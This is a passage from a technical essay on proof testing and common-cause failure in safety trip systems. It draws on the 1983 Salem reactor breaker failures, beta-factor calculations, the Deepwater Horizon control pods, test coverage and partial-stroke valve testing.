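The second calculation treats the breakers as independent. At time *t* after a test, the chance that both have failed is (*λt*)², and its average over the test interval *T* is *λ*²*T*²/3. Houston's staff found 21 breaker failures in 220 reactor-years and used a rate of 0.095 per year. This rate gives an interval of about 35 days. Each reactor has two of these breakers, so the rate per breaker should arguably be half that, which would lengthen the interval to over 70 days.

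The choice of failure data made an even larger difference. According to the memo, the interval would have been 2.5 years with the manufacturer's data. Houston presented the calculations as preliminary and warned that both models might be "grossly oversimplified".

The first model is the better guide to the danger because its one data point is an actual joint failure, whereas the second assumes that failures are independent, which Salem had just called into question. But with only one event, the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with rates that would put the interval anywhere between one day and seven months. The memo concluded that its results roughly supported the owner's figures, but it would be fairer to say that they did not rule them out.

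The owner also promised trial trips before restart. The manufacturer would operate each main release mechanism 25 times on a test breaker, and staff would then trip the installed breakers at least ten times. Twenty-five trips without a failure support an upper bound of about 11% on the chance of failure per trip. The trials were a worthwhile check for faulty assembly, but they could not show that a breaker would open after standing still for a month.

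In July, NRC (1983) called for functional testing of trip systems during operation at all light-water reactors, the standard American type. Owners had to show that their test intervals gave high availability, allowing for uncertain failure rates, uncertain rates of common-cause failure, reduced redundancy during a test, operator errors and wear from testing. Most did so through groups organised by reactor manufacturer. The evaluation for Babcock & Wilcox reactors is included in *Response to NRC Request for Additional Information* (1985) by GPU Nuclear, the company that ran Three Mile Island Unit 1.

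The group drew a block diagram of the whole trip system, from sensors to breakers. It took sensor failure rates from the event reports that plants file with the NRC, and breaker failure rates from operating experience. It then used a computer program to calculate how the chance of failure changed between monthly tests. The group repeated the calculation with more pessimistic inputs to see how much the uncertainties mattered, and concluded that monthly testing was consistent with high reliability.

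Many past breaker failures came from ageing bearing lubricant, which had an expected life of 10 to 11 years at operating temperature. A breaker with that lubricant would be far more likely to stick in its twelfth year than in its second, so a constant failure rate would be too high for the young breaker and too low for the old one. The owners planned to switch to a lubricant that had lasted the equivalent of about 100 years in accelerated tests, and they discounted past failures that it would have prevented. Discounting them is reasonable if the diagnosis is right, but it replaces part of the field record with a laboratory prediction. The group also planned to collect about two years of breaker data to check the fix.

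NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1989) accepted the existing test intervals for all operating reactors. The 1983 letter did not define "high availability", so the NRC's contractor compared the owners' results with earlier NRC estimates based on worldwide experience. NRC staff still advised caution with the numbers, because very reliable systems fail too rarely to provide much evidence.

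### The price of more frequent tests

Shortening the test interval *T* lowers the chance of failure on demand, *λT*/2, but cost is one reason not to test as often as possible. Green and Bell estimate that a single test costs about £81,200, of which £80,000 is production lost during an eight-hour shutdown. If the tank's test cost that much, testing every year instead of every two years would add about £40,600 a year. With one demand every ten years, the extra testing would prevent 0.0007 overfills a year, so each overfill prevented would cost about £58 million. That could still be worthwhile where an overfill can kill people, but a plant has to weigh it against other ways of spending the money on safety.

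Testing can also reduce protection if the plant keeps running while the channel is out of service. For a test lasting *τ* years, the average unavailability is then about *λT*/2 + *τ*/*T*, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*τ*/*λ*). For the example channel and a five-hour test, the best interval is about three and a half months, which gives an unavailability of 0.004. Weekly tests would give 0.03, about four times the unavailability with yearly tests. A second channel that stays in service during the test makes frequent testing safer, but the system still loses some redundancy.

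Houston raised this concern about Salem's weekly tests. While staff tested one breaker, the other breaker and the temporary substitute both took their signals from the same half of the logic, so one fault there could block an automatic trip. Staff might also forget to restore the system afterwards. The memo recommended a 30-day test interval for both release mechanisms. The Babcock & Wilcox group was less worried about wear because its breakers had a design life of 12,500 operations, enough for about 1,000 years of monthly tests.

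Many operators have since sought longer intervals. NRC's *Westinghouse RPS Surveillance Frequencies and Out of Service Times* describes one such proposal from owners of Westinghouse reactors. It would slightly lower the availability of the trip system but also cause fewer unnecessary trips, which carry their own risks. A licence amendment that Marshall of the NRC sent to the operator of the Hope Creek reactor lengthened some intervals from 18 to 24 months and others from 36 to 48.

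In the thesis *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, Kriescher (2025) proposes doubling the usual test intervals for emergency shutdown valves in the process industry, from six months to a year for partial closure and from one year to two for full closure, and argues that this need not compromise safety. Doubling both intervals doubles the PFD by the simple formula, so the argument needs either spare margin in the original design or a better estimate of what each test finds. Kriescher relies on a model of expert judgement for that estimate. Failure counts from valves that had gone two years between full tests would be more convincing.

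For reactor trip systems, the NRC's 1989 evaluation found little to gain from testing more often than monthly. Weekly testing would cut the chance of failure by less than a factor of four at best, and the extra stress on the equipment might make a common-cause failure more likely. The owners' analyses had already found that common-cause failure and human error accounted for most of the remaining risk.

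## Why redundant channels fail together

The Salem 1 reactor needed only one of its two trip breakers to open for an automatic shutdown. In February 1983, both breakers failed to open on two automatic shutdown signals three days apart, and operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. After the first failure, they restarted the reactor without knowing that its automatic trip had not worked.

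### The two failures at Salem

Each breaker had two attachments that could open it. In the undervoltage attachment, a latch held back a lever as long as the protection system supplied voltage. When the system cut the voltage, the latch was supposed to release the lever, which would lift a trip bar inside the breaker. The shunt attachment opened the breaker when it received current. Automatic signals went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch operated both.

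On 22 February the reactor was starting up and had reached 20% power when the plant lost part of its electrical supply. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of both events, describes water levels in the steam generators falling rapidly. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. Dircks (1983) reports in *Salem Restart Status Report* that the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before he could trip the reactor. The manual trip came about three seconds after the protection system had signalled an automatic one. Neither breaker had responded to the automatic signal, but the manual trip worked through the shunt attachments and the rods dropped. The plant's staff investigated why the manual trip had been necessary but did not notice that the breakers had failed to respond to the automatic signal.

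On 25 February the reactor was starting up again, at 12% power, when low water in a steam generator set off another automatic trip signal. Again neither breaker opened. According to the plant's own account (Frahm, 1983, *Licensee Event Report*), the operators tripped the reactor manually 25 seconds later, which the NRC's first bulletin rounded to about 30. Alarms had shown that the protection system had signalled a trip, but the operators neither understood nor trusted them. Dircks reports that they could not tell whether a red light on the panel meant that the system had signalled a trip or that the breakers had opened. They tripped the reactor based on their own reading of its condition, and recognised about half an hour later that the protection system had failed.

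NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, stated that the mechanism of the earlier trip, manual or automatic, "cannot be ascertained". The next day, after questions from NRC staff, the owner re-examined a computer printout from 22 February, which had been available for four days, and found that both breakers had failed then too.

The reactor was not damaged, and at low power the operators had more than enough time to act. At full power they would have had between 40 and 100 seconds, depending on the reactor's design, according to slides attached to NRC's *ACRS Meeting Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983). The later NRC analysis estimated the combined chance of core damage from the two events at 0.0046, or about 1 in 220. That is probably too high, because the model did not account for the low power.

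### What the two breakers had in common

Rausand and Lundteigen, in their lecture slides *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish root causes, which explain why a part fails, from coupling factors, which explain why several parts fail together.

The probable root cause at Salem was friction in the undervoltage attachment. Dircks lists dust, wear, missing lubricant, corrosion from the wrong lubricant and nicks from vibration as possible contributors. NRC staff thought their effects had accumulated and that wear from frequent use was the most probable main cause. The lever may also have pushed too weakly. Westinghouse, which made the breakers, rejected any whose trip bar needed more than 31 ounces of force to lift, but one of six Salem breakers measured afterwards needed 38. Westinghouse had set no minimum for the force the attachment had to deliver. The exact cause remains uncertain,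 partly because plant staff lubricated all but one of the failed attachments soon after the second event, and nobody could then reproduce the failure.

The coupling factors are clearer. The breakers had the same design, and the plant had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. In January 1983 they also received the same faulty repair, after trouble at the neighbouring reactor, Salem 2. NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* records that Salem 2's breaker B failed a test in August 1982. On 6 January 1983 its breaker A failed to open on a real trip signal, but breaker B opened and the reactor shut down normally. An operator noticed that A was still closed.

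Staff then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage attachments on that breaker and on all the Unit 1 trip breakers, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. They were right to suspect the other breakers, but the work did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The work orders classed it as not safety related, so the quality department did not review it. The breakers were missing from the list that staff used to look up safety classifications, and nobody consulted the engineering department, although the plant's rules required this in such cases. If the January lubrication did cause corrosion, it helped to disable two of the other breakers.

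Both Unit 1 breakers nevertheless worked during trips on 20 February, two days before they failed. The formula *λT*/2 would give a very small chance of failure so soon after a successful operation. But it assumes that a mechanism that has just worked is as good as new, which isn't true of a worn latch that sticks intermittently.

Westinghouse had known about the problem for nine years. In December 1973 a breaker at the H. B. Robinson plant failed a routine test because of friction in the same linkage. In a February 1974 letter, which the NRC attached to its bulletin, Westinghouse recommended cleaning and light lubrication, initially every six months. Breakers at several other plants later failed in similar ways, but only one breaker of the pair stuck each time, so those reactors still tripped.

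Poor maintenance does not fully explain the breaker failures. NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983) reports that seven of the 28 plants with this type of breaker had not followed the 1974 recommendations, yet none of the 28 reported a failure in the tests ordered after Salem. NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* found malfunctions of the attachment at only two sites besides Salem. A neglected breaker can work for years, and one successful test is weak evidence that it has no intermittent fault.

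Tests of other breaker types found clusters of faults. At Maine Yankee, three of eight breakers took between 1.9 and 10.3 seconds to open, instead of less than a tenth of a second. If each breaker independently had a 1% chance of being slow, three or more of the eight would be slow in about one of every 18,500 rounds of testing. A shared condition is a much better explanation, and all three breakers met their time limit after cleaning and lubrication.

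### Putting a number on shared failures

Engineers usually represent common-cause failure with a single number, β, the fraction of dangerous failures that disable both channels at once. The remaining failures, at a rate of (1 − β)*λ*, affect one channel at a time. A support page from the consultancy exida gives the formula for one-out-of-two voting:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)*λT*)²/3 + β*λT*/2

The first term is Houston's formula for two independent breakers, with the failure rate reduced to cover only the separate failures. The second term treats the shared failures as failures of a single channel, because redundancy does not protect against them.

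With the values used earlier for the petrol tank, *λ* = 0.014 a year and *T* = 1 year, a single channel has a PFD of 0.007. If β is 0.1, separate failures contribute 0.00005 and shared failures 0.0007. The total PFD is about 0.00075, roughly nine times lower than for a single channel. If the channels were fully independent, it would be about a hundred times lower.

| Share of failures that disable both channels (β) | PFD of the pair | Improvement over one channel |
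|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000065 | 107 times |
| 1% | 0.00013 | 52 times |
| 5% | 0.00041 | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.00075 | 9 times |
| 20% | 0.0014 | 5 times |
| 100% | 0.007 | None |

Even if only 1% of each channel's failures are shared (β = 1%), shared failures account for slightly more than half of the pair's total probability of failure. A second channel can reduce the probability of failure by at most a factor of 1/β, however reliable each channel is. If the channels are assumed to fail independently, this pair reaches safety integrity level 4, but with a β of 10% it reaches only level 3.

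Adding more identical channels hardly lowers the PFD. With three channels, any one of which can trip the plant, separate failures become negligible but the 0.0007 from shared causes remains, so the PFD falls only from 0.00075 to 0.0007. The simple model is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that every shared cause disables every channel. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, add a correction factor that depends on the voting arrangement. Running the same AI monitor several times on the same log has a similar weakness, because most of the problems one run misses will be missed by the others.

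Testing more often still helps, but less than with independent channels. Halving the test interval would cut the PFD to a quarter if the channels were fully independent, but cuts it only to about half when β is 10%. Plants can also test the channels alternately, as Salem did by testing one breaker each month. The next test of either breaker then reveals a lasting shared fault, provided that whoever finds the fault in one breaker immediately checks the other.

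Common-cause failure can lower the calculated PFD. With two-out-of-two voting, raising β while keeping λ fixed makes more of the failures overlap, so there are fewer occasions when a broken channel blocks the trip. In the exida page's example, a β of 10% lowers the PFD only from 0.014 to 0.0133, which is too small an improvement to justify accepting shared failures.

The right β is hard to find. The NRC analysis of Salem normally gives the first breaker a 0.0015 chance of failing and the second a 19% chance if the first has failed. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.00028, over a hundred times higher than if they were independent. The same 19% makes the January failure at Salem 2 look serious, even though one breaker worked that day. The NRC estimate of the chance of core damage for that event is 0.00044, about a fifth of the figure for each February event at Salem 1.

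Plant records give only a rough check on such values. Houston's memo on test intervals used 21 breaker failures and one joint failure, drawn from slightly different samples. Those counts suggest a β of about 5%, but with a single joint failure the 95% range runs from about 0.1% to more than 25%. Only pooling more data can narrow that range. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its β values on operational experience for this reason. A pooled value still describes an average plant, so it could not have shown Salem's owner that the plant's β was well above average in early 1983, after a bad repair on both breakers.

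### How redundancy hides faults

A real trip can hide a failed channel, as a combined test can, because once the plant is safe, nobody has an obvious reason to check the other path. On 22 February, the manual trip hid the failure of both automatic trips. The single-breaker failure at Salem 2 could also easily have gone unnoticed if an operator had not looked at the breaker's position.

The same thing can happen within a single breaker. At San Onofre in California, the automatic signal went to both the undervoltage and the shunt attachments. NRC's *Bulletin 83-04* (1983) reports that the operator tested the undervoltage attachments on 3 and 8 March 1983, with both reactors shut down. Four breakers failed to open, three at Unit 2 and one at Unit 3. Every test with the shunt attachment succeeded, so a real signal would have tripped either reactor, and a test of both attachments together would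 have passed despite the four undervoltage failures.

Undetected single faults gradually remove the benefit of redundancy. Suppose two independent channels, each with the failure rate in the example, are tested together once a year, and the test shows only whether at least one of them works. A failure in one channel can then go undetected for years, until the other also fails. Over ten years the average PFD is about *λ*² × 10 × *T*/2, or 0.001. That is 15 times higher than if each channel were tested separately, although the system would probably have passed every yearly test.

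An immediate manual trip can hide a failure of the automatic one. After Salem, NRC staff wanted operators to trip the reactor by hand as soon as they saw an automatic trip demand, without first checking whether the automatic trip had worked. According to the NRC minutes, E. Epler, a consultant to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the NRC's work, objected that this would conceal failures of the automatic system, as had just happened at Salem. The staff answered that nobody should diagnose a protection system while the reactor is running, and that operators could check afterwards what had opened the breakers.

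The staff were right about the order, because operators may have less than a minute to act when a reactor fails to trip. But the policy depends on somebody checking. Salem's staff had a printout for 22 February and did not read it closely enough, because the plant had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip. Dircks reports that the owner then wrote one and promised that, until the printouts were easier to read, a supervisor who understood them would examine each one before a restart.

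### The control pods on the Deepwater Horizon

Two redundant channels can also have different faults. The Deepwater Horizon was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on 20 April 2010. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, included a blind shear ram, whose blades were meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Two identical control pods, one blue and one yellow, could each operate the ram in an emergency.

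The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found both pods faulty, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says*. A wiring error in the blue pod led to a battery failure that disabled it. The yellow pod had a different wiring error and a different battery failure, but these two faults happened to cancel each other out, so the pod could probably still operate the ram that night.

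The yellow pod would probably have passed a functional test in that condition. A technician who then replaced the bad battery but missed the wiring error might have disabled the pod while trying to restore it. The test would not have shown that every part was sound, but a wiring inspection could have exposed the error.

It is less certain that this was a common-cause failure. Two wiring errors and two battery failures in a pair of identical pods would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated, and poor checking is the obvious possible cause. *Board faults key device in BP oil spill* (Borenstein, 2014) reports the board's conclusion that the device had not been tested properly and its criticism of management. But the faults differed, and one inadequate inspection system can miss two unrelated mistakes without having caused either. The distinction hardly matters to someone relying on the preventer,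 because either situation must be counted as a loss of independence in the β model.

The pods also shared a single blind shear ram, so even if both had worked perfectly, sealing the well would have depended on that ram. WorkBoat attributes the failure to seal the well to drill pipe that had buckled inside the preventer.

### Diversity as a remedy

The usual remedy for common-cause failure is diversity, which means using different mechanisms for the same safety action so that one cause is less likely to disable them all. The reactor trip system at Salem had little diversity. In the NRC minutes, staff call the Westinghouse design the most vulnerable of the three they compared because it relied on the fewest breakers and sent automatic signals to only one kind of attachment.

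The NRC's *Issue 75* lists the remedies the commission ordered. Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt attachment as well. Citing the potential for common-cause failure, NRC staff also proposed a more extensive change, a separate trip system with its own way of cutting power to the rods.

William Kerr, who chaired the advisory committee's meeting in May 1983, doubted that the staff's main remedy addressed what had gone wrong. The staff had blamed poor maintenance and management, but mainly proposed more equipment. Kerr asked, "How does this fix match the problem?" The staff replied that diversity addressed one part of it, the vulnerability of the Westinghouse breakers to a shared failure, and that other programmes would deal with maintenance and management.

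Kerr's objection is persuasive because diversity removes only some coupling factors. Two different mechanisms don't share a design flaw, but the same technicians may service both using the same wrong instructions, and both may be exposed to the same dust. A plant that neglects one device may well neglect both, and the second device adds work for a maintenance department that is already failing.

The events still support the staff's answer. Salem's shunt attachments were on the same breakers in the same plant as the undervoltage attachments, and they worked on both days when the undervoltage attachments failed. San Onofre's shunt attachments passed every test. Neglect can affect different mechanisms differently, and the NRC minutes suggest why that mattered here. The undervoltage devices delivered only slightly more force than they needed, so a little extra friction was enough to stop them.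 Differences in how often the devices were operated may also have contributed at Salem, where plant staff operated the shunt attachments every week but tested each undervoltage attachment only every two months.

The two attachments also have different weaknesses. A loss of power disables the shunt attachment but should release the undervoltage one, whose weak point is its latch. A shared cause would have to produce both kinds of fault to disable both attachments.

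Experience with one mechanism does not show that the other is reliable, though. Breaker manufacturers had cited their product's long record outside the nuclear industry as evidence of its reliability. NRC staff told the committee that this record came from shunt attachments, not from the undervoltage attachments that reactors relied on for automatic trips.

Two attachments on one breaker also share the breaker itself. On 2 July 1987 a trip breaker at McGuire 2 in North Carolina failed to open on manual demands from the control room because it had jammed mechanically in the closed position (NRC, 1988). A second attachment, however different from the first, is little use if the mechanism it pushes will not move. This is the best argument for a separate means of cutting the power, even though a separate means costs more than connecting one extra coil.

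It is hard to say how much these remedies improved safety. Before Salem, the NRC had estimated that a Westinghouse trip system would fail in about 3 demands out of 100,000, and the staff expected its remedies to return the failure rate to that level. By the rule used earlier for passed tests, it would take about 100,000 demands without a failure to support that figure. The remedies also came slowly. An NRC bulletin issued after a trip in October 1985 still included instructions for Westinghouse plants that had not connected the automatic signal to the shunt attachment. Once a plant had made that connection, either attachment could hide a fault in the other, so the NRC also required each to be tested separately.

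## What a functional test must exercise

Two plants can each record a yearly test of the same tank trip and have done very different things. At one, a technician sends a false "full" signal to the logic unit and checks that a lamp lights. At the other, petrol rises to the sensor and staff time how long the flow takes to stop. Four questions show how much a test is worth:

1. Does it start at the real sensor and end at the real effect on the process?
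2. Does it exercise each redundant path alone?
3. Does it reproduce the conditions of a real demand?
4. Does it measure the response time and compare it with the time available before harm?

PFD calculations typically assume that the test reveals every undetected dangerous failure. HSE's proof-testing guidance for its specialist inspectors notes that real tests sometimes don't, and lists reasons. Testing would destroy some components, such as canisters of powder for suppressing explosions. Some tests would expose workers to high pressure or toxic materials, and others can't be done by the usual method while the process is running. Some failure modes have no direct test. Finally, the test method may miss faults that a better one would find, which is the only one of these problems a plant can fix just by rewriting its procedure.

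### From the real sensor to the real effect

Wood, in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, defines the ideal test as one that runs "from the process initiation of the input to the process effect of the output". Wood, who works at a large chlorine plant in Runcorn, England, accepts that many tests fall short of this.

A common shortcut is to isolate a pressure sensor from the process, raise its pressure past the trip point with a hand pump, and watch the valve move. *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?* (Stewart, 2017) lists faults that this test can miss. The connection between the process and the sensor may have failed, the valve may move without sealing, the whole response may be too slow, or a weak power supply may have disabled the fault alarms.

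According to Wood, testing with the real fluid is fairly easy for pressure sensors but can be difficult for level sensors and flow meters built into a pipe. Built-in test functions are an attractive substitute, but they reveal only some of the hidden faults. On the petrol tank, a technician could show that the switch works by lifting the float with a rod, but a collapsed float like those at Hatch 2 would pass this test because the rod would lift it in place of the liquid.

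A test can also stop too early at the output end of the channel, by confirming that a trip breaker opens without checking that it passes on signals to other equipment. In the NRC account reproduced in *Closeout of IE Bulletin 85-02* (Foley, Dean and Hennick), the Cook 2 reactor tripped from about 80% power on 29 October 1985, and one of its two trip breakers failed to open. The other breaker shut the reactor down, but two of the four feedwater isolation valves stayed open because their closing signal should have come from contacts in the failed breaker.

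### Each redundant path alone

After the Salem failures, the NRC's letter of July 1983 required tests during operation that included "independent testing of the diverse trip features". At plants with trip breakers, staff have to operate the undervoltage and shunt attachments one at a time, while keeping the other from acting. General Electric reactors use valves to insert their rods, so the requirement covered the pilot valves, the backup valves and all the circuits that activate them.

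Some plants could not run these tests without shutting down. The NRC required their owners to justify not modifying the plant, and would consider alternatives only in special circumstances where the plant could achieve high reliability another way. The burden of proof belonged with the owners because they know best what a modification would cost and have the strongest motive to avoid it.

NRC also required tests after maintenance to show that equipment could perform its safety function before it returned to service. This requirement is sensible, but it would probably not have prevented the Salem failures. Both breakers worked on 20 February, after their faulty January repair, so they might well have passed a single test after the work.

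The logic may also contain redundant paths, such as two parallel relay contacts that can each carry the trip signal. Closing both at once hides a failed contact, just as a combined test hides a failed channel. In two-out-of-three voting, any of three pairs of channels can trip the plant, so testing every voting configuration, as Green and Bell ask, takes three separate trips.

American reactors had trouble with this part of testing for years. The NRC had already published several notices about it when it issued *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), a letter that asked every reactor operator to act and required a written response. The draft, *Proposed Generic Communication Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1995), asked plants to review their surveillance procedures, the written instructions for routine tests. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' comments on the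 final version, *Proposed Final Generic Letter, "Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits"* (1995), attributed the letter to "continuing problems" with how operators were correcting known deficiencies. At least one operator then reported deficiencies of its own, and the NRC's catalogue entry for that report, *Submits LER 96-003-00 re GL 96-01 testing deficiencies* (2020), records that the operator expected to finish its review and corrections before restarting from an outage.

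Gaps of this kind are hard to see from the test results, which are all passes. A more reliable way to find them is to mark on the circuit diagram each contact that a test operates on its own, since any contact left unmarked has no individual test.

### The conditions of a real demand

Plants usually test shutdown valves when the process is down and there is no pressure difference across the valve. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* calls this the least demanding operating condition. A valve that closes easily with no flow in the pipe may stall against full flow. Valves also generally have more friction to overcome in cold weather, so a plant that tests only in summer will overestimate how well they close in winter.

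When staff can't reproduce the worst conditions, they can measure how much force the mechanism has beyond what it needs. The undervoltage attachment on the Cook 2 breakers was supposed to deliver at least 50 ounces of force, 30 to move the trip bar and 20 as margin. To check the margin, a technician hangs a 20-ounce weight on the trip bar and cuts the voltage. The margin is adequate if the attachment still trips the breaker.

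Tests after the failure found that the margin on the breaker that stuck had fallen to 5 ounces or less. The other breaker had opened correctly on the day of the failure, but its margin was also less than 20 ounces. It could have passed an ordinary opening test. Both attachments were four months old, and the failed one had operated about 75 times. The manufacturer's life tests had led to intervals of 200 operations for lubrication and 1,250 for replacement, so counting operations gave no warning.

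The NRC then required a margin test at Westinghouse plants that had this type of breaker and had not yet connected the automatic signal to the shunt attachment. With the 20-ounce weight in place, the attachment had to trip the breaker three times in succession, before any lubrication or other maintenance. In the monthly tests that followed, if one breaker failed, staff had to test the other within eight hours. Three passes alone would be weak evidence, since by the rule for clean records they are compatible with a failure chance of up to 63%. Each pass with the weight is far more informative, because the attachment can then overcome more friction than was present during the test.

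### Response time

A trip fails if it takes longer than the process safety time, which is how long the process takes to reach a harmful state if the trip does nothing. If petrol enters the tank at 10 cubic metres a minute and there is room for 40 cubic metres above the high-level sensor, the process safety time is four minutes. The sensor's reaction, the logic and the valve's travel must together take less time than that, with a margin, so the plant might set a limit of two minutes from the moment the liquid reaches the sensor until the flow stops.

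Only a timed test can check whether a device acts within its required time. The three slow breakers at Maine Yankee all opened eventually, so an observer without a timer would have passed them. A valve can also close too quickly, which in a long pipeline sends a pressure surge back towards the pump.

The trend in response times is useful even when every result is within the limit. Control Global treats a lengthening response time as a sign of growing friction. If the tank's valve took 40 seconds to close two years ago, 50 last year and 75 this year, it needs attention even though it passed all three tests.

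### Tests in overlapping segments

Many plants test the sensor, the logic and the valve on different dates, because the parts need different test intervals or the valve can only close during a shutdown. Control Global accepts these separate tests if they overlap, so that together they cover everything a full test would. It also recommends one end-to-end test at the start and more during major shutdowns.

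The overlap is necessary because faults can occur where the separately tested parts connect. On the tank, one technician might wet the sensor and measure its signal at the end of the cable. Another might inject a signal into the logic unit and watch the valve close. If the sensor signals "full" with a low current and the logic unit is set to trip on a high one, both tests can pass even though the valve will not close when the tank is full. Neither test would detect a loose terminal between the cable and the logic unit either. Both faults would be found if the first test continued until the logic unit registered "full" and the second began at the sensor's end of the cable.

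### What a partial-stroke test reveals

In a partial-stroke test, the valve moves part of the way towards closed and then returns, so the process keeps running. Control Global gives a typical movement of 10–20% of full travel, while Stewart gives 5–10%. The test shows that the stem isn't stuck and that the parts that release the valve work, but not that the valve can close fully or stop the flow once closed.

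HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* works through the benefit for a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year, using illustrative figures.

| Failure | Rate per year | Does a partial stroke reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The solenoid fails to vent, so the valve is not released | 0.005 | Yes |
| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve does not close fully, or it leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

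Staff can fully test the valve only when the plant shuts down, which happens every four years. Without partial strokes, the PFD is 0.016 × 4/2, or 0.032. With a partial stroke every three months, the first two failures contribute 0.009 × 0.25/2, or about 0.001. The other two can still go undetected for up to four years and contribute 0.007 × 4/2, or 0.014. The total is about 0.015, less than half the original figure.

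Moving the valve more often hardly helps after that. Even with a partial stroke every hour, the PFD would not fall below 0.014, mostly because of the unknown failures. If a partial stroke revealed half of them, the total PFD would be 0.0095 instead of 0.015, which corresponds to safety integrity level 2 instead of level 1, but nobody can say with confidence what share it would reveal.

### Test coverage

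Test coverage, *C*, is the share of dangerous undetected failures that a test reveals. If *C* is below 1, the failures that the test misses last until a full overhaul makes the equipment as good as new. With *M* years between overhauls:

PFD ≈ *CλT*/2 + (1 − *C*)*λM*/2

For the tank trip, let *λ* be 0.014 a year as before, with yearly tests, an overhaul every ten years and a coverage of 0.8. The first term is 0.8 × 0.014 × 1/2, or 0.0056. The second term, for the fifth of failures that the yearly test misses, is 0.2 × 0.014 × 10/2, or 0.014. The PFD is 0.0196, and the missed failures account for more than two-thirds of it. A perfect test would give a PFD of 0.007. With one demand in ten years, the average time between overfills falls from 1,400 years with a perfect test to 510.

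| Test coverage | PFD with yearly tests | PFD with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0070 | 0.0006 |
| 95% | 0.0102 | 0.0041 |
| 90% | 0.0133 | 0.0075 |
| 80% | 0.0196 | 0.0145 |
| 70% | 0.0259 | 0.0214 |

Testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the probability of failure on demand (PFD) to a twelfth if the test finds every dangerous fault, but by only about a quarter if it finds 80% of them. In the 80% case, overhauling the valve every five years instead of every ten would reduce the PFD more than monthly testing does, to 0.0126, even with yearly tests. With yearly tests and a ten-year overhaul, the test would have to find just over 95% of dangerous faults for the PFD to stay within safety integrity level 2.

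The average also does not show that the chance of a hidden fault rises between overhauls, from close to zero just after one to nearly 4% just before the next. Most of that 4% comes from faults that nine yearly tests could not have found.

HSE also gives a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the longest interval between tests should be much less than 1, so that a test finds a fault before a demand occurs. The tank has 0.1 demands a year, and some faults can be found only at the ten-yearly overhaul, so for those faults the product is 1. Ten years is therefore too long for this tank, whatever the average PFD, because the first sign of such a fault could easily be a petrol spill.

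Real coverage is often well below 100%. Stewart, of the consultancy exida, puts typical values at 40–90%. Confirming that a valve makes its full stroke finds about 70% of its hidden dangerous faults, and possibly far fewer if the valve has to seal tightly. In Stewart's example of a high-level trip with a 25-year life, assuming perfect tests overstated the risk reduction by a factor of 8.5. Incomplete coverage is probably the main cause, because the formula alone gives a factor of 8.2 for a valve with 70% coverage and no overhaul in 25 years. It isn't the only cause, since the comparison also changed the test duration and the quality of maintenance.

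Engineers estimate *C* by listing the ways each component can fail, giving each failure a rate, and marking whether the test would reveal it. The HSE table is a short version of this analysis, with a coverage of 9/16, or 56%. The estimate depends on how complete the list is, because it leaves out any failure that nobody has thought of.

Low manual test coverage doesn't necessarily mean poor equipment. Stewart compares two products that each have 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the first, self-diagnosis detects 10 and the manual test detects 72 of the other 90, a coverage of 80%. In the second, self-diagnosis detects 90 and the same manual test detects only 2 of the other 10, a coverage of 20%. The second product is safer because only 8 failures go undetected, compared with 18 in the first.

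Control Global warns against treating the coverage figure as a remedy. Entering 75% in the calculation makes the PFD more realistic, but the other quarter of the dangerous faults can still happen and stay hidden. The plant has to improve the test or replace the parts the test doesn't reach.

### Are full tests too disruptive?

Operations staff are often reluctant to allow a full test because it may stop production. Control Global notes that even partial-stroke tests, which engineers specify to avoid a shutdown, sometimes don't happen because operations staff won't agree to them.

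The Runcorn site had 4,460 instrumented protective functions, 72% of which ranked below safety integrity level 1. After an HSE inspector asked for a consistent approach to these low-ranking functions, Wood argued that testing all of them would take staff away from more useful safety work. A cost-benefit calculation supported testing them only where an accident would be worse than an injury that keeps someone off work for more than three days. Those tests could take place every two to four years.

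Wood works for the company that pays for the tests, but the argument is sound within limits. A test that prevents almost no harm isn't worth much disruption, and the site continued formal tests of all 1,260 functions at levels 1 and 2, which include the important trips. A site can reasonably limit disruption by choosing carefully which functions to test, but not by testing an important one badly.

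Much of the disruption is avoidable. A delivery to the tank has to end anyway, so the test can use the trip to end it. A plant that runs for years without stopping can do the full test at each planned shutdown, and in between it can test the system in segments and partially stroke the valves. Wood would also let a simple function skip a test if it had worked in a real demand during the past 12 months. The records must show that the whole channel acted, for example that the flow fell to zero, and a separate measurement should confirm that it acted at the right setting. A record that the plant shut down safely is not enough, as Salem showed.

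Design choices cause some of the disruption from testing. Control Global notes that engineers can easily choose instruments without considering how they will be tested, because someone else will do the testing. A bypass pipe around a shutdown valve lets staff close the valve fully while the process runs. The trip gives no protection during that time, so the process-industry standard requires other measures, such as a person standing by to stop the flow. Parts that a test would destroy are usually replaced regularly instead.

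### A test of the tank trip

The following test takes place during an ordinary delivery to a tank 10 metres in diameter. The limits are illustrative and are based on the flow and spare room given above.

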